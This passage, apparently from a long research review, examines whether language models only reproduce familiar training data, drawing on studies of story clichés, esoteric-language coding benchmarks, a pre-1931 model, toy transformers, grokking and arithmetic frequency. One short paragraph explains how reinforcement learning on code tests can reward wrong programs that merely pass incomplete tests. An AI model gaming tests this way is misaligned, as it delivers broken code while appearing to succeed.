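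| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The 11 words are rare in novels and in the pretraining data, the huge body of text the base model learned from. They are more common in the later training data, especially in its final stages. At least one of them appeared in 3.0% of the stories that the model learned to imitate, 8.0% of those in the preference data, which is used to train a model to favour better answers, and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning.

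Even in the later training data, only about 4% of the stories contained any of these words, far too few for frequency alone to explain the output. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that later training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in those stories, and leaves harmless characters such as lighthouse keepers. They did not retrain a model without the lighthouse stories, so this remains a guess.

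### What a prompt selects after later training

The lighthouse stories are a problem for the claim that a prompt lands in a region of pretraining text and produces something typical of that region. The models used the name Elias about 600 times as often as it appears in the fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data, but the region for "Write a story" should contain all kinds of fiction, with very few characters called Elias.

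Xie and colleagues' account of how a model infers a task suggests how this could happen. A request for a story with no further details fits almost every kind of story, so the result depends mostly on the prior, which is how probable each kind was to begin with. Suppose gentle stories about lighthouse keepers make up 1 in 1,000 stories in the pretraining data. If later training multiplies their weight by 1,000 and leaves the others unchanged, the odds become 1,000 to 999, and about half of all stories will be of this kind. Later training can therefore have this effect just by raising the probability of stories the model could already write.

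This explanation also predicts that a more detailed prompt will weaken the effect by ruling out most lighthouse stories. Hamilton and Mimno mention seeing similar behaviour with more complex prompts, but they concentrated on simple ones, so they did not measure how quickly the effect fades.

Chollet's view can accommodate these results, because examples from later training also count as training data, and the latent space can keep its shape while some regions become much easier to reach. But "familiar" then has to mean more than "common in the training text", because a small set of examples that the developers rewarded can matter more than billions of other pages.

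The same process may explain why Walsh and colleagues found so many quatrains and words such as "whisper" and "echo" in GPT poems. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) reports that later training also reduces variation in theme, emotion and style in fiction. For poetry, the link is still inferred from prose, because Hamilton and Mimno traced only stories and OpenAI keeps the training data for its GPT models private.

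## Computer code

Programs are much more repetitive than English prose. *On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012) measured the difference using simple models that predict each token from the few before it. The models' uncertainty levelled off at a little under 8 bits per token for English, but fell to roughly half that for Java programs. Eight bits is the uncertainty of a choice among 256 equally likely tokens, and 4 bits is that of a choice among 16.

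Java's strict grammar only partly explains why Java code is predictable. A model trained on one Java project predicted the rest of that project better than it predicted other Java projects, so programmers must also be repeating names and phrases of their own. Low conditional entropy is a plausible reason why code is easy for models, although this explanation didn't work for verse.

But these figures are averages, and a single wrong token can break a program. Low entropy therefore helps explain why a model's code looks right more than why it works. Suppose a line of code has 20 tokens, 17 with 0.5 bits of uncertainty each and three with 6 bits each. The average is about 1.3 bits, but the three hard tokens may be the ones that determine what the line does, such as a variable's name or the choice between "<" and "<=".

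### Supply and automatic tests

Models also have a huge amount of public code to learn from. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) counted 684,596 projects labelled Python and 648,084 labelled JavaScript on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Many programs come with tests, which are short scripts that check for the right output. Developers can use these for reinforcement learning. The model writes several programs for a task, a computer runs each one against the tests, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the choices that led to a passing program. No expert has to judge the answers, so developers can repeat this on a huge scale.

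A test only covers the cases its author thought of. If a task asks for the larger of two numbers and the tests use the pairs (2, 5) and (1, 9), a program that always returns the second number will pass. The training rewards any program that passes the tests, so it can reward incorrect programs unless the tests are thorough.

A model's own successful programs act as new training data, so it can become familiar with solutions that no person has written. Developers decide which programming languages get this extra training. Sharma and Chopra argue that nobody has a commercial reason to provide it for obscure joke languages, which makes those languages useful for testing.

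### What code teaches a model about other tasks

In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) tested whether training a model on code helps it with anything besides code. They trained small models of 374 million parameters on mixtures of English web pages and code. In one series, they kept the total at 132 billion tokens, so more code meant less English. In the other, they kept the English at 132 billion tokens and added code.

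Training on more code made the models better at turning English sentences into logical notation. For "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed", a model had to write a formula that marks the hedgehog as the one eating, the cake as the thing eaten, and the bed as the cake's location. The hardest sentences put a familiar structure in a new position, such as using a phrase like "on the bed" to describe the subject when it had described only objects in the training examples. With the simpler of two notations, the trend lines for accuracy on these sentences rose by about 15 and 17 percentage points between no code and all code, although no model trained on code alone. Code also helped with arithmetic, but when it replaced English, accuracy peaked at 40 to 50% code.

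But models that had seen more code did worse at putting sentences such as "our vultures admired her walrus above some zebra" into the passive, even when Petty and colleagues added the code without removing any English. They also did worse at working out what an indirect answer implies, and at general-knowledge questions such as how many legs a horse has.

The passive and the logical notation both require a model to work out who did what to whom and rearrange the parts. Training on more code helped only when the output looked like code, which fits the idea that models depend on similarity to their training text. But the models learned more than surface form. The extra code made little difference to how often they balanced their brackets, so most of the improvement came from putting the right words in the right roles.

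### The same problems in unfamiliar languages

Programming allows a fairly direct test of familiarity, because researchers can pose the same problem in a common language and a rare one. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to counting how many pairs in a list are out of order. They asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to solve them in five esoteric languages, which are deliberately strange and have almost no practical use.

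Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. A Befunge-98 program runs in several directions across a two-dimensional grid. Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda programs combine a few basic functions, and Shakespeare programs are written as dialogue in a play. All five languages can in principle express any program that Python can. The prompt included the language's documentation, and a program had to pass six tests to count as correct.

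The table shows the best score any model achieved with any of five prompting methods, some of which let the model revise its program up to five times after seeing the results of running it. The last column comes from *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), which gave GPT-5.4 a workspace where it could edit files and run code any number of times.

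| Language | GitHub projects | Best score from prompting | GPT-5.4 with a workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% | not tested |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

Without a workspace, the models solved only problems from the easiest quarter of the set. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Letting the models try each problem eight times also made little difference.

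The type of error varied between languages. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70 to 100% of GPT-5.4's programs broke the language's rules and could not start. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15 to 20% failed this way, and many more ran but gave the wrong output. These programs often seemed to follow the right method, but used the wrong memory cell in Brainfuck or moved the wrong way across the grid in Befunge-98.

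These results support Chollet less strongly than they appear to, because esoteric languages are harder to use as well as rarer. A Python programmer can sort a list with one command, while a Brainfuck programmer has to move numbers between cells one step at a time. The benchmark uses the same problems in each language, but a clean test of familiarity would also keep the number of steps the same. The number of GitHub projects also predicts the scores poorly, since Brainfuck has more than 20 times as many as Befunge-98 but a lower score.

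### Agents that write their own tools

A coding agent is a model in a harness that lets it edit files, run programs and read the results. Sharma and colleagues tested six agents on four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one session per language. It could submit up to three answers per problem, and hidden tests checked each answer. Overall, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%.

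Agents had scored much lower in an earlier test. The EsoLang-Bench website lists a top score of 13.8% on Brainfuck, by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. GPT-5.4 was also running in Codex when it scored 98.8%.

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it themselves, although nothing in their instructions suggested this. On one problem, Opus first wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test. In Python, an agent can name memory cells and reuse working arithmetic, while in handwritten Brainfuck it has to track every position itself, and one small edit can break everything after it.

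When Sharma and colleagues banned the generators, Opus solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. The agents needed a familiar language to write the generators in, but not necessarily Python. JavaScript and Rust worked about as well for GPT-5.4, and nearly as well for Opus.

Sharma and colleagues found that forbidding generators made little difference for Whitespace and Shakespeare. GPT-5.4 had failed on every Whitespace problem in the first study, even with five rounds of feedback, but solved them all in a workspace. There it could run unlimited tests, save programs that worked and adapt them for later problems, which probably helped.

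Telling weaker agents about the strategy didn't help. With written advice to build generators, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 Brainfuck problems. When Sharma and colleagues gave it a small library of working Python parts, with no solutions to the problems, it solved 64. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 4 to 7. If a prompt only pointed to something stored in the model, a clear description of the method might have been enough to retrieve it. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use the parts but apparently couldn't build them.

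The agents' scores are hard to reconcile with Chollet's claim that familiarity is everything. Brainfuck is by far the most common of the four languages, yet five of the six agents got their lowest or joint-lowest score on it. Sonnet solved 15% of the Brainfuck problems but 70% of the Shakespeare ones, even though Shakespeare has only 11 GitHub projects. How awkward a language is to write seems to matter more here than how rare it is.

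A defender of the interpolation view can reply that the agents succeeded by converting an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. Programmers have published tools that convert ordinary code into Brainfuck, so the strategy itself may have been in the training data. Sharma and colleagues can't inspect that data, and they don't claim that the languages were completely new to the models. Chollet also treats systems that search while they work as a separate case. Still, a system that can reliably convert new problems into familiar ones has some ability to handle new problems, even if each piece of the solution is ordinary.

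### Lattice

All the esoteric languages existed before the models were trained, but Lattice, according to its designer, was created after the training cutoff of the Claude model that wrote programs in it. Its syntax closely resembles Rust's, but it has an unusual system for controlling changes to data. A program can change a value that is "fluid" but not one that is "crystal", and commands such as "freeze" and "thaw" move values between these states while the program runs.

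The designer reports that Claude wrote the parts that resemble Rust correctly on the first attempt. Claude needed one or two examples for new constructs based on familiar ideas, such as a block that builds a value in the fluid state and returns it as crystal. For features with no close equivalent elsewhere, such as linking two values so that freezing one freezes the other, it needed an explicit description. It could then use these features, but it never suggested them unprompted.

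Claude eventually wrote a 4,955-line compiler for Lattice in Lattice. A compiler translates any program written in a language into instructions that a machine can run, so this one had to handle features that exist in no other language. Claude could hardly have copied it from a compiler in its training data.

Lattice was absent from Claude's training, but Claude could consult the language's original implementation, a 38-chapter handbook and 815 test files, all of which it had written earlier under the designer's direction. The designer also didn't count failures or try a language that looked nothing like Rust, so the case shows that Claude can use a language it wasn't trained on, but not how reliably.

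Claude sometimes mistakenly changed a crystal value in a way that Rust would allow but Lattice does not, or tried to send a fluid value between parts of a program that accept only crystal ones. It seems to have fallen back on the nearest language it knew, as the interpolation view predicts. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) describes a more controlled test for this habit, which keeps the syntax of a small C-like language but changes what its programs do. Versions of Python that count list items from one instead of zero work on the same principle.

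### A model from 1930

Claude's training data included computer programs, though none in Lattice. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) tested a model whose training data should contain no programs at all. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases.

They tested models of this kind, in several sizes, on problems from HumanEval, a standard Python test in which a model completes a function from its description. The prompt contained a few other Python functions as examples, and a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change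 to an example in the prompt.

In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, wrapping round at the end. If a is 0, then y is 24, and 24 + 5 = 29 wraps round to 3, which is d. Talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed the plus sign to a minus. This is correct because 3 − 5 = −2 wraps round to 24, which is y.

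Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. Books from before 1931 explain ciphers and how subtraction undoes addition, so talkie may have applied a familiar idea in a notation it had never seen. But it had 100 attempts and only had to change one character in a program it could copy, so luck is hard to rule out.

Some later text also got into the training data. The 13-billion-parameter model can produce a few facts about the Second World War and the United Nations, and *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) also cites talkie as a case of leakage. Text about computing could have got in the same way, though the very simple programs show no sign of it.

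Talkie codes poorly partly because it is a fairly weak model in general, and not just because its training data lacks code. Luo and colleagues report that it answered 55.8% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 50.8% for GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019, and 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a small modern one. Scanning errors in old documents also make them harder to learn from. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on uncorrected scans learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

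Talkie can learn more about programming from further training. *talkie-1930-coder*, published by a developer under the name ricdomolm, trained it on 100,000 records of an agent fixing software. Talkie then solved 4.48% of 446 real bug reports from Python projects, averaged over five runs. The version that began with web text solved 5.75% after the same training, and the margins of error overlap. Starting from the modern web seems to have given little advantage after this much training on code.

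These scores are low by current standards. *mini-coder* describes similar training for Qwen 3 models, with 400,000 records, and Featherless' *mini-coder-4b* page lists a score of 26.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model on a version of the same test. The talkie coder shows that a model can learn to fix some real programs without first being trained on a large part of the world's code. It doesn't show that a model can succeed without familiar data, because the extra training supplied that data.

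### Known ideas in new syntax

If models transfer ideas between programming languages, they should represent what a program does separately from the language it is written in. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in recent open models, including two versions of Gemma 4. They gave a model a coding request followed by a fixed closing text, then blocked its access to the request. The model could often still write the program, so the vectors for the closing text must have contained the task.

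They then changed one function into another by adding the difference between their average vectors, the same kind of arithmetic that links "king" to "queen". This worked even when they calculated the difference entirely from requests in other programming languages. When they separately added a function and a language to a prompt that mentioned neither, the model often wrote that function in that language. Changing the function, the language and the choice between looping and recursion at once was much harder.

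The models also did more than store a copy of an example. When a program was in its prompt, one Gemma model reproduced it word for word in 39 of 40 trials. Without the program in the prompt, the model still wrote a correct version in 31 of 40 trials, but never an identical one. In another experiment, Christensen and colleagues trained models on an invented algorithm written only in Python, and the models could then write it in several other languages.

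This is the reverse of the esoteric-language test. Christensen and colleagues added new algorithms to languages the models knew, while Sharma and Chopra asked for ordinary algorithms in languages the models hardly knew. The separation between function and language helps explain how a model could do the second task too. But the model would still need a good representation of the new language, and the experiments don't show that it can build one from a manual.

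The summary of an earlier version of *EsoLang-Bench* concluded that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model already knows and don't enable genuine learning. This fits the tiny gain from three solved examples but is too strong as a general claim. Sharma and Chopra themselves cite a study in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language related to Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. Models seem to learn a new notation from a prompt much more easily when the notation resembles one they know, as Claude did with Lattice.

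Coding agents can make up for some of this missing familiarity by experimenting. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) describes an agent built to do this, which searches a language's manual and runs code to check its understanding. But experiments help only a model that can learn from the results. When Sharma and colleagues raised the limit on test runs, Opus solved more problems in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, while Haiku stayed near zero.

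It is unclear how much of the failure without a workspace comes from unfamiliarity and how much from the awkwardness of the languages. A better test would give the model only one attempt in an invented language with all of Python's features but entirely new words and punctuation. If accuracy stayed close to 100%, the low scores in Brainfuck would mostly reflect that language's difficulty. A collapse in accuracy would give Chollet much stronger support. GPT-5's 98% on the smaller invented grammars suggests that a strong model could cope with new vocabulary alone, though translating a sentence by rule is much simpler than writing a program.

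## Small models whose training data is fully known

Outsiders can't check what GPT-5.4's training data contained, and even talkie's developers could not keep out every text written after 1930. Small experimental models avoid this problem because a computer program generates all their training data. Researchers know exactly which problems a model was trained on, and they can change one feature of the data, train the model again and compare the results. But the tasks are far simpler than what people ask chatbots to do.

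### Lines and waves

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on lists of numbers instead of text. Each list alternated between inputs and outputs of a single function. For the function that doubles its input, a list might begin 1, 2, 3, 6, 5, 10, and if the next input was 4, the model would learn to predict 8. The model had 9.5 million parameters and saw about a billion lists, each with a newly drawn function.

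In one experiment, every function multiplied 20 inputs by fixed numbers and added the results. All 20 inputs affected the output in half the training lists, but only two did in the other half. The model had to infer from the examples which kind of function had produced them, and it predicted each kind about as well as a model trained on that kind alone. Models trained on only one kind did badly on the other. Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account describes this sort of choice between known tasks.

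When between three and seven inputs mattered, the model's predictions fell between those of the two specialised models. Yadlowsky and colleagues therefore tested whether a model could also combine families of functions that have less in common. They trained one on straight lines and sine waves, and it continued either kind accurately from a few examples. When they added a line and a wave together to make a sloping wave, its predictions were reasonable if one part dominated, but erratic and unlike the examples if both contributed substantially.

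This is a failure to interpolate in the geometric sense. A half-and-half sum of a line and a wave lies midway between them, so it is inside the convex hull of the functions the model was trained on. Chollet's manifold version fits this result better, because lines and waves can form two separate surfaces with the sums in the gap between them. But he also describes a model as a database whose programs blend into one another, and the programs for lines and waves did not blend here.

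The model also failed on waves that were very rare in training. The average frequency was 1, and only about 100 of the billion lists would have had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. Accuracy stayed high for moderately rare frequencies and then fell steeply, as Chollet's wording implies. However, fast waves are also harder to fit, since they can rise and fall several times between neighbouring examples.

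### Enough variety to solve new tasks

A model can do much better on unfamiliar tasks if its training tasks are varied enough. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on a limited set of tasks. In each task, the output was the sum of eight inputs, each multiplied by a fixed number, plus random noise. Each task had its own multipliers, and the researchers then tested the model on tasks with new ones.

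A model could solve such problems by comparing them with stored tasks or by working out the multipliers afresh. Suppose there is only one multiplier, the training tasks were "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 3", and the new task is "multiply by 2.2". A model that relies on stored tasks weights each one by how well it fits the examples, then averages them. At the experiment's noise level, one example (input 1, output 2.2) gives an estimate of 2.66. Four such examples give 3.00, which is further from 2.2, because the extra examples shift the weight towards "multiply by 3", the closer of the two stored tasks.

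Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, calculates the multiplier directly from the examples but shrinks it towards zero, by less as examples accumulate. It gives 1.76 after one example and 2.07 after four, and approaches 2.2 as more are added.

When the model had seen no more than about 64 tasks, it learned to average stored tasks. With more tasks, it increasingly resembled ridge regression, even though averaging was still the best possible strategy for the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues put the threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Somewhat below it, further training on the same tasks made the model rely more on stored tasks. Above it, further training brought the model closer to ridge regression, and so made it better at tasks it had never seen. A smaller model's threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

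They also tested tasks midway between two training tasks. The model did as badly on these as the averaging method when it was trained on 32 tasks, but as well as ridge regression when it was trained on 32,768. It therefore needed to train on enough tasks before it could interpolate between them, even in the plainest sense.

With only eight multipliers, most new tasks lie inside the convex hull of tens of thousands of random training tasks, so the model's success could still be interpolation in the geometric sense. That is much less plausible for tasks with 32 multipliers. A model trained on about a million of these also stayed close to ridge regression on new tasks, even though at least four in five new tasks would lie outside the convex hull of the training tasks, by a calculation like the earlier one for points in a ball. The threshold rose only from about 16,000 tasks with eight multipliers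 to about 65,000 with 32, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of multipliers.

These results are compatible with the failure on lines and waves, because all the new tasks came from the same family as the training tasks. The model learned a method for that family by training on varied tasks within it, and nothing suggests that it could also have fitted a sine wave. Chollet could call ridge regression a vector program and the examples its inputs. But the model did not need this program to predict the training data, since averaging stored tasks would have done so slightly better. The training process therefore affects what a model learns, as well as the data.

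### Written-out reasoning on new problems

Chain-of-thought is the working a model writes out before its answer. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested whether models can use it on problems unlike those in their training data. They trained models on two operations that change short strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem in the main test required two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the answer.

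The models solved every problem when the combination had appeared in training. The table shows what happened with new combinations.

| Combinations in training | Combination tested | Correct working | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| replace–replace, replace–move, move–replace | move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| replace–move, move–replace, move–move | replace–replace | 100% | 0.01% |
| replace–move | move–replace | 0% | 100% |
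| move–replace | replace–move | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the models did the first operation correctly but then tended to apply the wrong second one, following the most similar combination from training. In the last two, they did the operations in the order they had learned and got the right answer by luck, because the order doesn't affect the result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way).

Other changes caused similar failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four. Models trained only on problems with a fixed number of operations failed when that number changed. Inserting a meaningless symbol into the prompt also lowered accuracy. Zhao and colleagues concluded that apparent reasoning can be a "mirage" produced by memorised or interpolated patterns.

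The models failed, but their training data did little to favor the intended rule over others. In the first row of the table, every training problem that started with moving a letter then called for replacing the letters, so the rule "after moving, always replace" fits that data as well as "do whatever the prompt asks for next". With two operations and three combinations, the models were trained on far less variety than Raventós and colleagues' models. When Zhao and colleagues continued the training with data in which about 15 examples in 100,000 used the missing combination, the models quickly learned to handle it.

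Zhao and colleagues also prove that a model's average error on test problems is at most its training error plus an amount that grows with the difference between the training and test data. Because this is an upper bound, it can't show that a model will fail on unfamiliar problems. If none of the test problems could have appeared in training, the bound is more than twice the largest possible error, so it rules nothing out.

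Sean Goedecke, in the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, argues that the model in the original experiment, with about 600,000 parameters, was too small to reason. He also thinks the task required only computation, whereas real reasoning means choosing between approaches and changing course, which is why reasoning models so often write "wait". He objects, too, that Zhao and colleagues did not compare the models with people, who also struggle outside their own fields.

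A later version of the study mostly answers the objection about size. Zhao and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and fine-tuned two existing ones, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, with similar results. The objection about computation is weaker than it sounds, because a model that can't reliably follow two fixed steps is unlikely to do better when it also has to choose them. A comparison with people would be useful but hard to make fair, because people would already know what "move" means, whereas a model trained from scratch can learn it only from the examples.

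Experiments that got the opposite result are a stronger reply. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) studied models that have learned each step of a problem but were not trained on the steps combined in the required way. A model might learn to translate English into French and French into German, and then translate English into German through French. They prove that the error on the whole problem is at most the sum of the errors on its steps, multiplied by a factor that does not depend on the number of steps. If that factor is 1 and each of ten steps goes wrong 1% of the time, the answer goes wrong at most 10% of the time.

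In their experiments, models trained to write out their steps generalized from short chains to longer ones they hadn't seen, while models trained without the steps failed to. The written steps had to keep track of the current state, so that each new step looked like one from training. Familiarity therefore matters, but for single steps rather than whole problems. Because errors can add up, long problems can still be harder than short ones made of the same familiar steps, contrary to Chollet's claim that complexity doesn't matter.

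*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) similarly reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning on problems needing at most four steps also solved problems needing up to 11. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning helped models solve games with more numbers and find solutions with new structures, though some structures remained difficult.

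However, knowing the individual steps may not be enough for a model to learn to combine them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts worked well if the model's earlier training had included two-part problems. Without them, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. Some earlier training on combining steps seems to have been necessary, although another study cited in *Select and Improve* found that reinforcement learning could teach this from scratch.

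### From a memorised table to an algorithm

A model can also go from memorising to generalising while its training data stays the same. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that small networks could learn their training examples perfectly while doing no better than chance on unseen examples, and then get those right too after much more training. This delay is known as grokking.

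Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network did addition modulo 113, in which numbers start again from 0 after 112, as hours do on a clock. Thus 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its size or order. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered these perfectly but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

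By then, the network was using trigonometry, representing each number as an angle on a circle by storing the angle's cosine and sine. On a clock face with 113 hours, the number a would be at 360a/113 degrees. The network used five circles, and adding 1 moved the hand by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 hours, depending on the circle.

To add a and b, the network combines their angles using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching identity for sines. It then scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. The correct answer gets the highest possible score, 1, because that angle is zero.

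A single circle would barely separate some wrong answers from the correct one. On the circle with steps of 14 hours, an answer that is off by 8 lands 112 hours away, almost a full turn, so it scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. The network adds up the scores from all five circles. If the circles have equal weights, the correct answer gets 5 and the one that is off by 8 gets only about 1.4.

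Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the network's output. Removing the contribution of any one of the five circles made the network's predictions much worse, and keeping only those five contributions reduced its prediction error by 70%. The evidence for the algorithm is unusually strong because it comes from changing the network as well as from patterns in its parameters.

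Gradual changes produced the sudden jump in accuracy. The network memorised its examples during the first 1,400 passes. It then built the trigonometric algorithm, although its predictions for unseen pairs hardly improved until about pass 9,400. Finally, it lost the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks a network's parameters. This favours the algorithm because it needs smaller parameters than the memorised table. Without weight decay or a similar restraint, the network didn't generalise.

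Later studies suggest that neither the delay nor this exact algorithm is inevitable. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on mathematical tasks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led networks to learn different methods for the same addition task.

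### Whether the algorithm interpolates

The network extrapolates in the geometric sense when it succeeds on unseen pairs. It receives each number as a separate symbol, so no pair is a weighted average of other pairs, and every unseen pair lies outside the convex hull of the training pairs.

Using angles to add numbers can count as interpolation in the broad sense. The possible pairs of angles form a doughnut-shaped surface with training pairs scattered all over it, so an unseen pair has training pairs around it. Interpolation along the circle can give exact answers. For example, in addition modulo 113, 56 + 56 gives 112 and 57 + 57 gives 1. The ordinary average of 112 and 1 is 56.5, which is wrong for 56 + 57, but the point midway between them along the circle is 0, which is right.

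Chollet can therefore explain this result as interpolation only if interpolation includes building a new space and running an exact algorithm in it. Such a broad definition is hard to reconcile with his statement that a model can only return what went into it and whatever lies close by. That statement was true of the network while it was memorising, but the finished network could fill in the 70% of the table that was left out of its training data.

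The result is consistent with his claim that deep learning can't put together a new program on the spot. The network needed thousands of passes over its training data to develop its algorithm, and then ran it with frozen parameters. It also can't handle any number outside the 113 in its training data, because it has no symbol for one.

### From small models to large ones

The successes of small models are better evidence about large models than the failures are. The addition network shows that a model trained on a finite set of examples can learn more than stored answers. The models that failed on sums of lines and waves, or on new pairs of letter operations, had very narrow training, and a large language model has seen far more variety. But Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks and count them. Nobody can therefore say whether a large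 model is above the threshold for a given kind of problem.

Yadlowsky and colleagues also tried to make their experiment more like language modelling by turning the numbers into tokens, but they couldn't get that model to learn well. Results from models that handle numbers directly may not apply to models that handle text.

An additional experiment in *Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026) tested a large language model directly on functions. The prompt named a type of curve and gave two points on it, both with inputs between −5 and 5. The model then had to give the curve's value at inputs from 10 to 10,000, without writing out any working. The test used three straight lines and three bell-shaped curves. The model broadly continued the lines, and it correctly gave values close to zero for the bell-shaped curves.

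The model didn't just repeat the local trend or give the same default answer for every large input, but the test was easier than the range of inputs suggests. Two points determine a straight line, so a line through (−1, 1) and (1, 5) must reach 20,003 at an input of 10,000. The bell curves are all practically zero at large inputs, so a model can answer correctly there without knowing the curve's centre or width, which two points aren't enough to determine.

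In their main experiments, which covered several models and types of curve, Lei and Cooper also found that naming the correct type of curve improved predictions within the usual range, while naming the wrong type made them worse, even though the points were the same. The name seems to act as what Chollet calls a program key.

The model also probably wasn't going beyond its training data in any strong sense. The inputs were far outside the range of the two points in the prompt, but lines, bell curves and numbers in the thousands are all common in ordinary text. The study shows that a language model can apply a familiar kind of function well beyond the examples it receives, but it doesn't test whether the model can do the same with an unfamiliar kind.

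## Arithmetic and altered puzzles

If a model's accuracy depends on how familiar a problem is, accuracy should fall as problems get rarer, even when the number of steps stays the same. Arithmetic and simple puzzles suit this test because anyone can count the steps and check the answers. The best-known experiments, from 2022 to 2024, show what kinds of mistakes language models make and how much reasoning training changed those mistakes, but the scores are too old to show what current models can do.

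### Common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J, which was trained on a public 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile. They counted how often each number appears in the Pile and asked the model questions such as "What is 23 times 18?", with the first number below 100 and the second between 1 and 50. They compared accuracy on the most common tenth of first numbers with accuracy on the rarest tenth.

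With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for numbers that are common in its training data, the Pile, than for rarer ones. It got 88.2% of the additions right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the rarer numbers appear millions of times in the Pile.

Difficulty probably explains part of the gap. Small and round numbers are common and easy to multiply, so 10 × 18 is both more familiar and easier than 97 × 18. Razeghi and colleagues say they make no causal claim. Difficulty is a less plausible explanation for the gap of more than 20 points between multiplying by 24 and multiplying by 23, but that is only one pair of numbers.

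Converting decades into years only requires appending a zero. GPT-J did this with 99.6% accuracy after eight examples, with no gap between common and rare numbers. Its accuracy at converting years into months was 45.4%, and the gap was 55 points. A number's frequency seems to have mattered only where the model had not fully learned the rule.

### Shift ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. To decode a message with a shift of 2, a reader moves every letter back two places, so "Ygnn" becomes "Well". With a shift of 13, "Jryy" becomes "Well". People on internet forums use the 13-letter shift to hide spoilers, and *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) estimates that it is about 60 times as common online as the 2-letter shift.

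GPT-4 had to decode 100 ordinary English sentences for each of the 25 possible shifts of the alphabet. Every prompt named the shift and included an example.

| Shift | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 13 | about 50% |
| Any other | below 3% |

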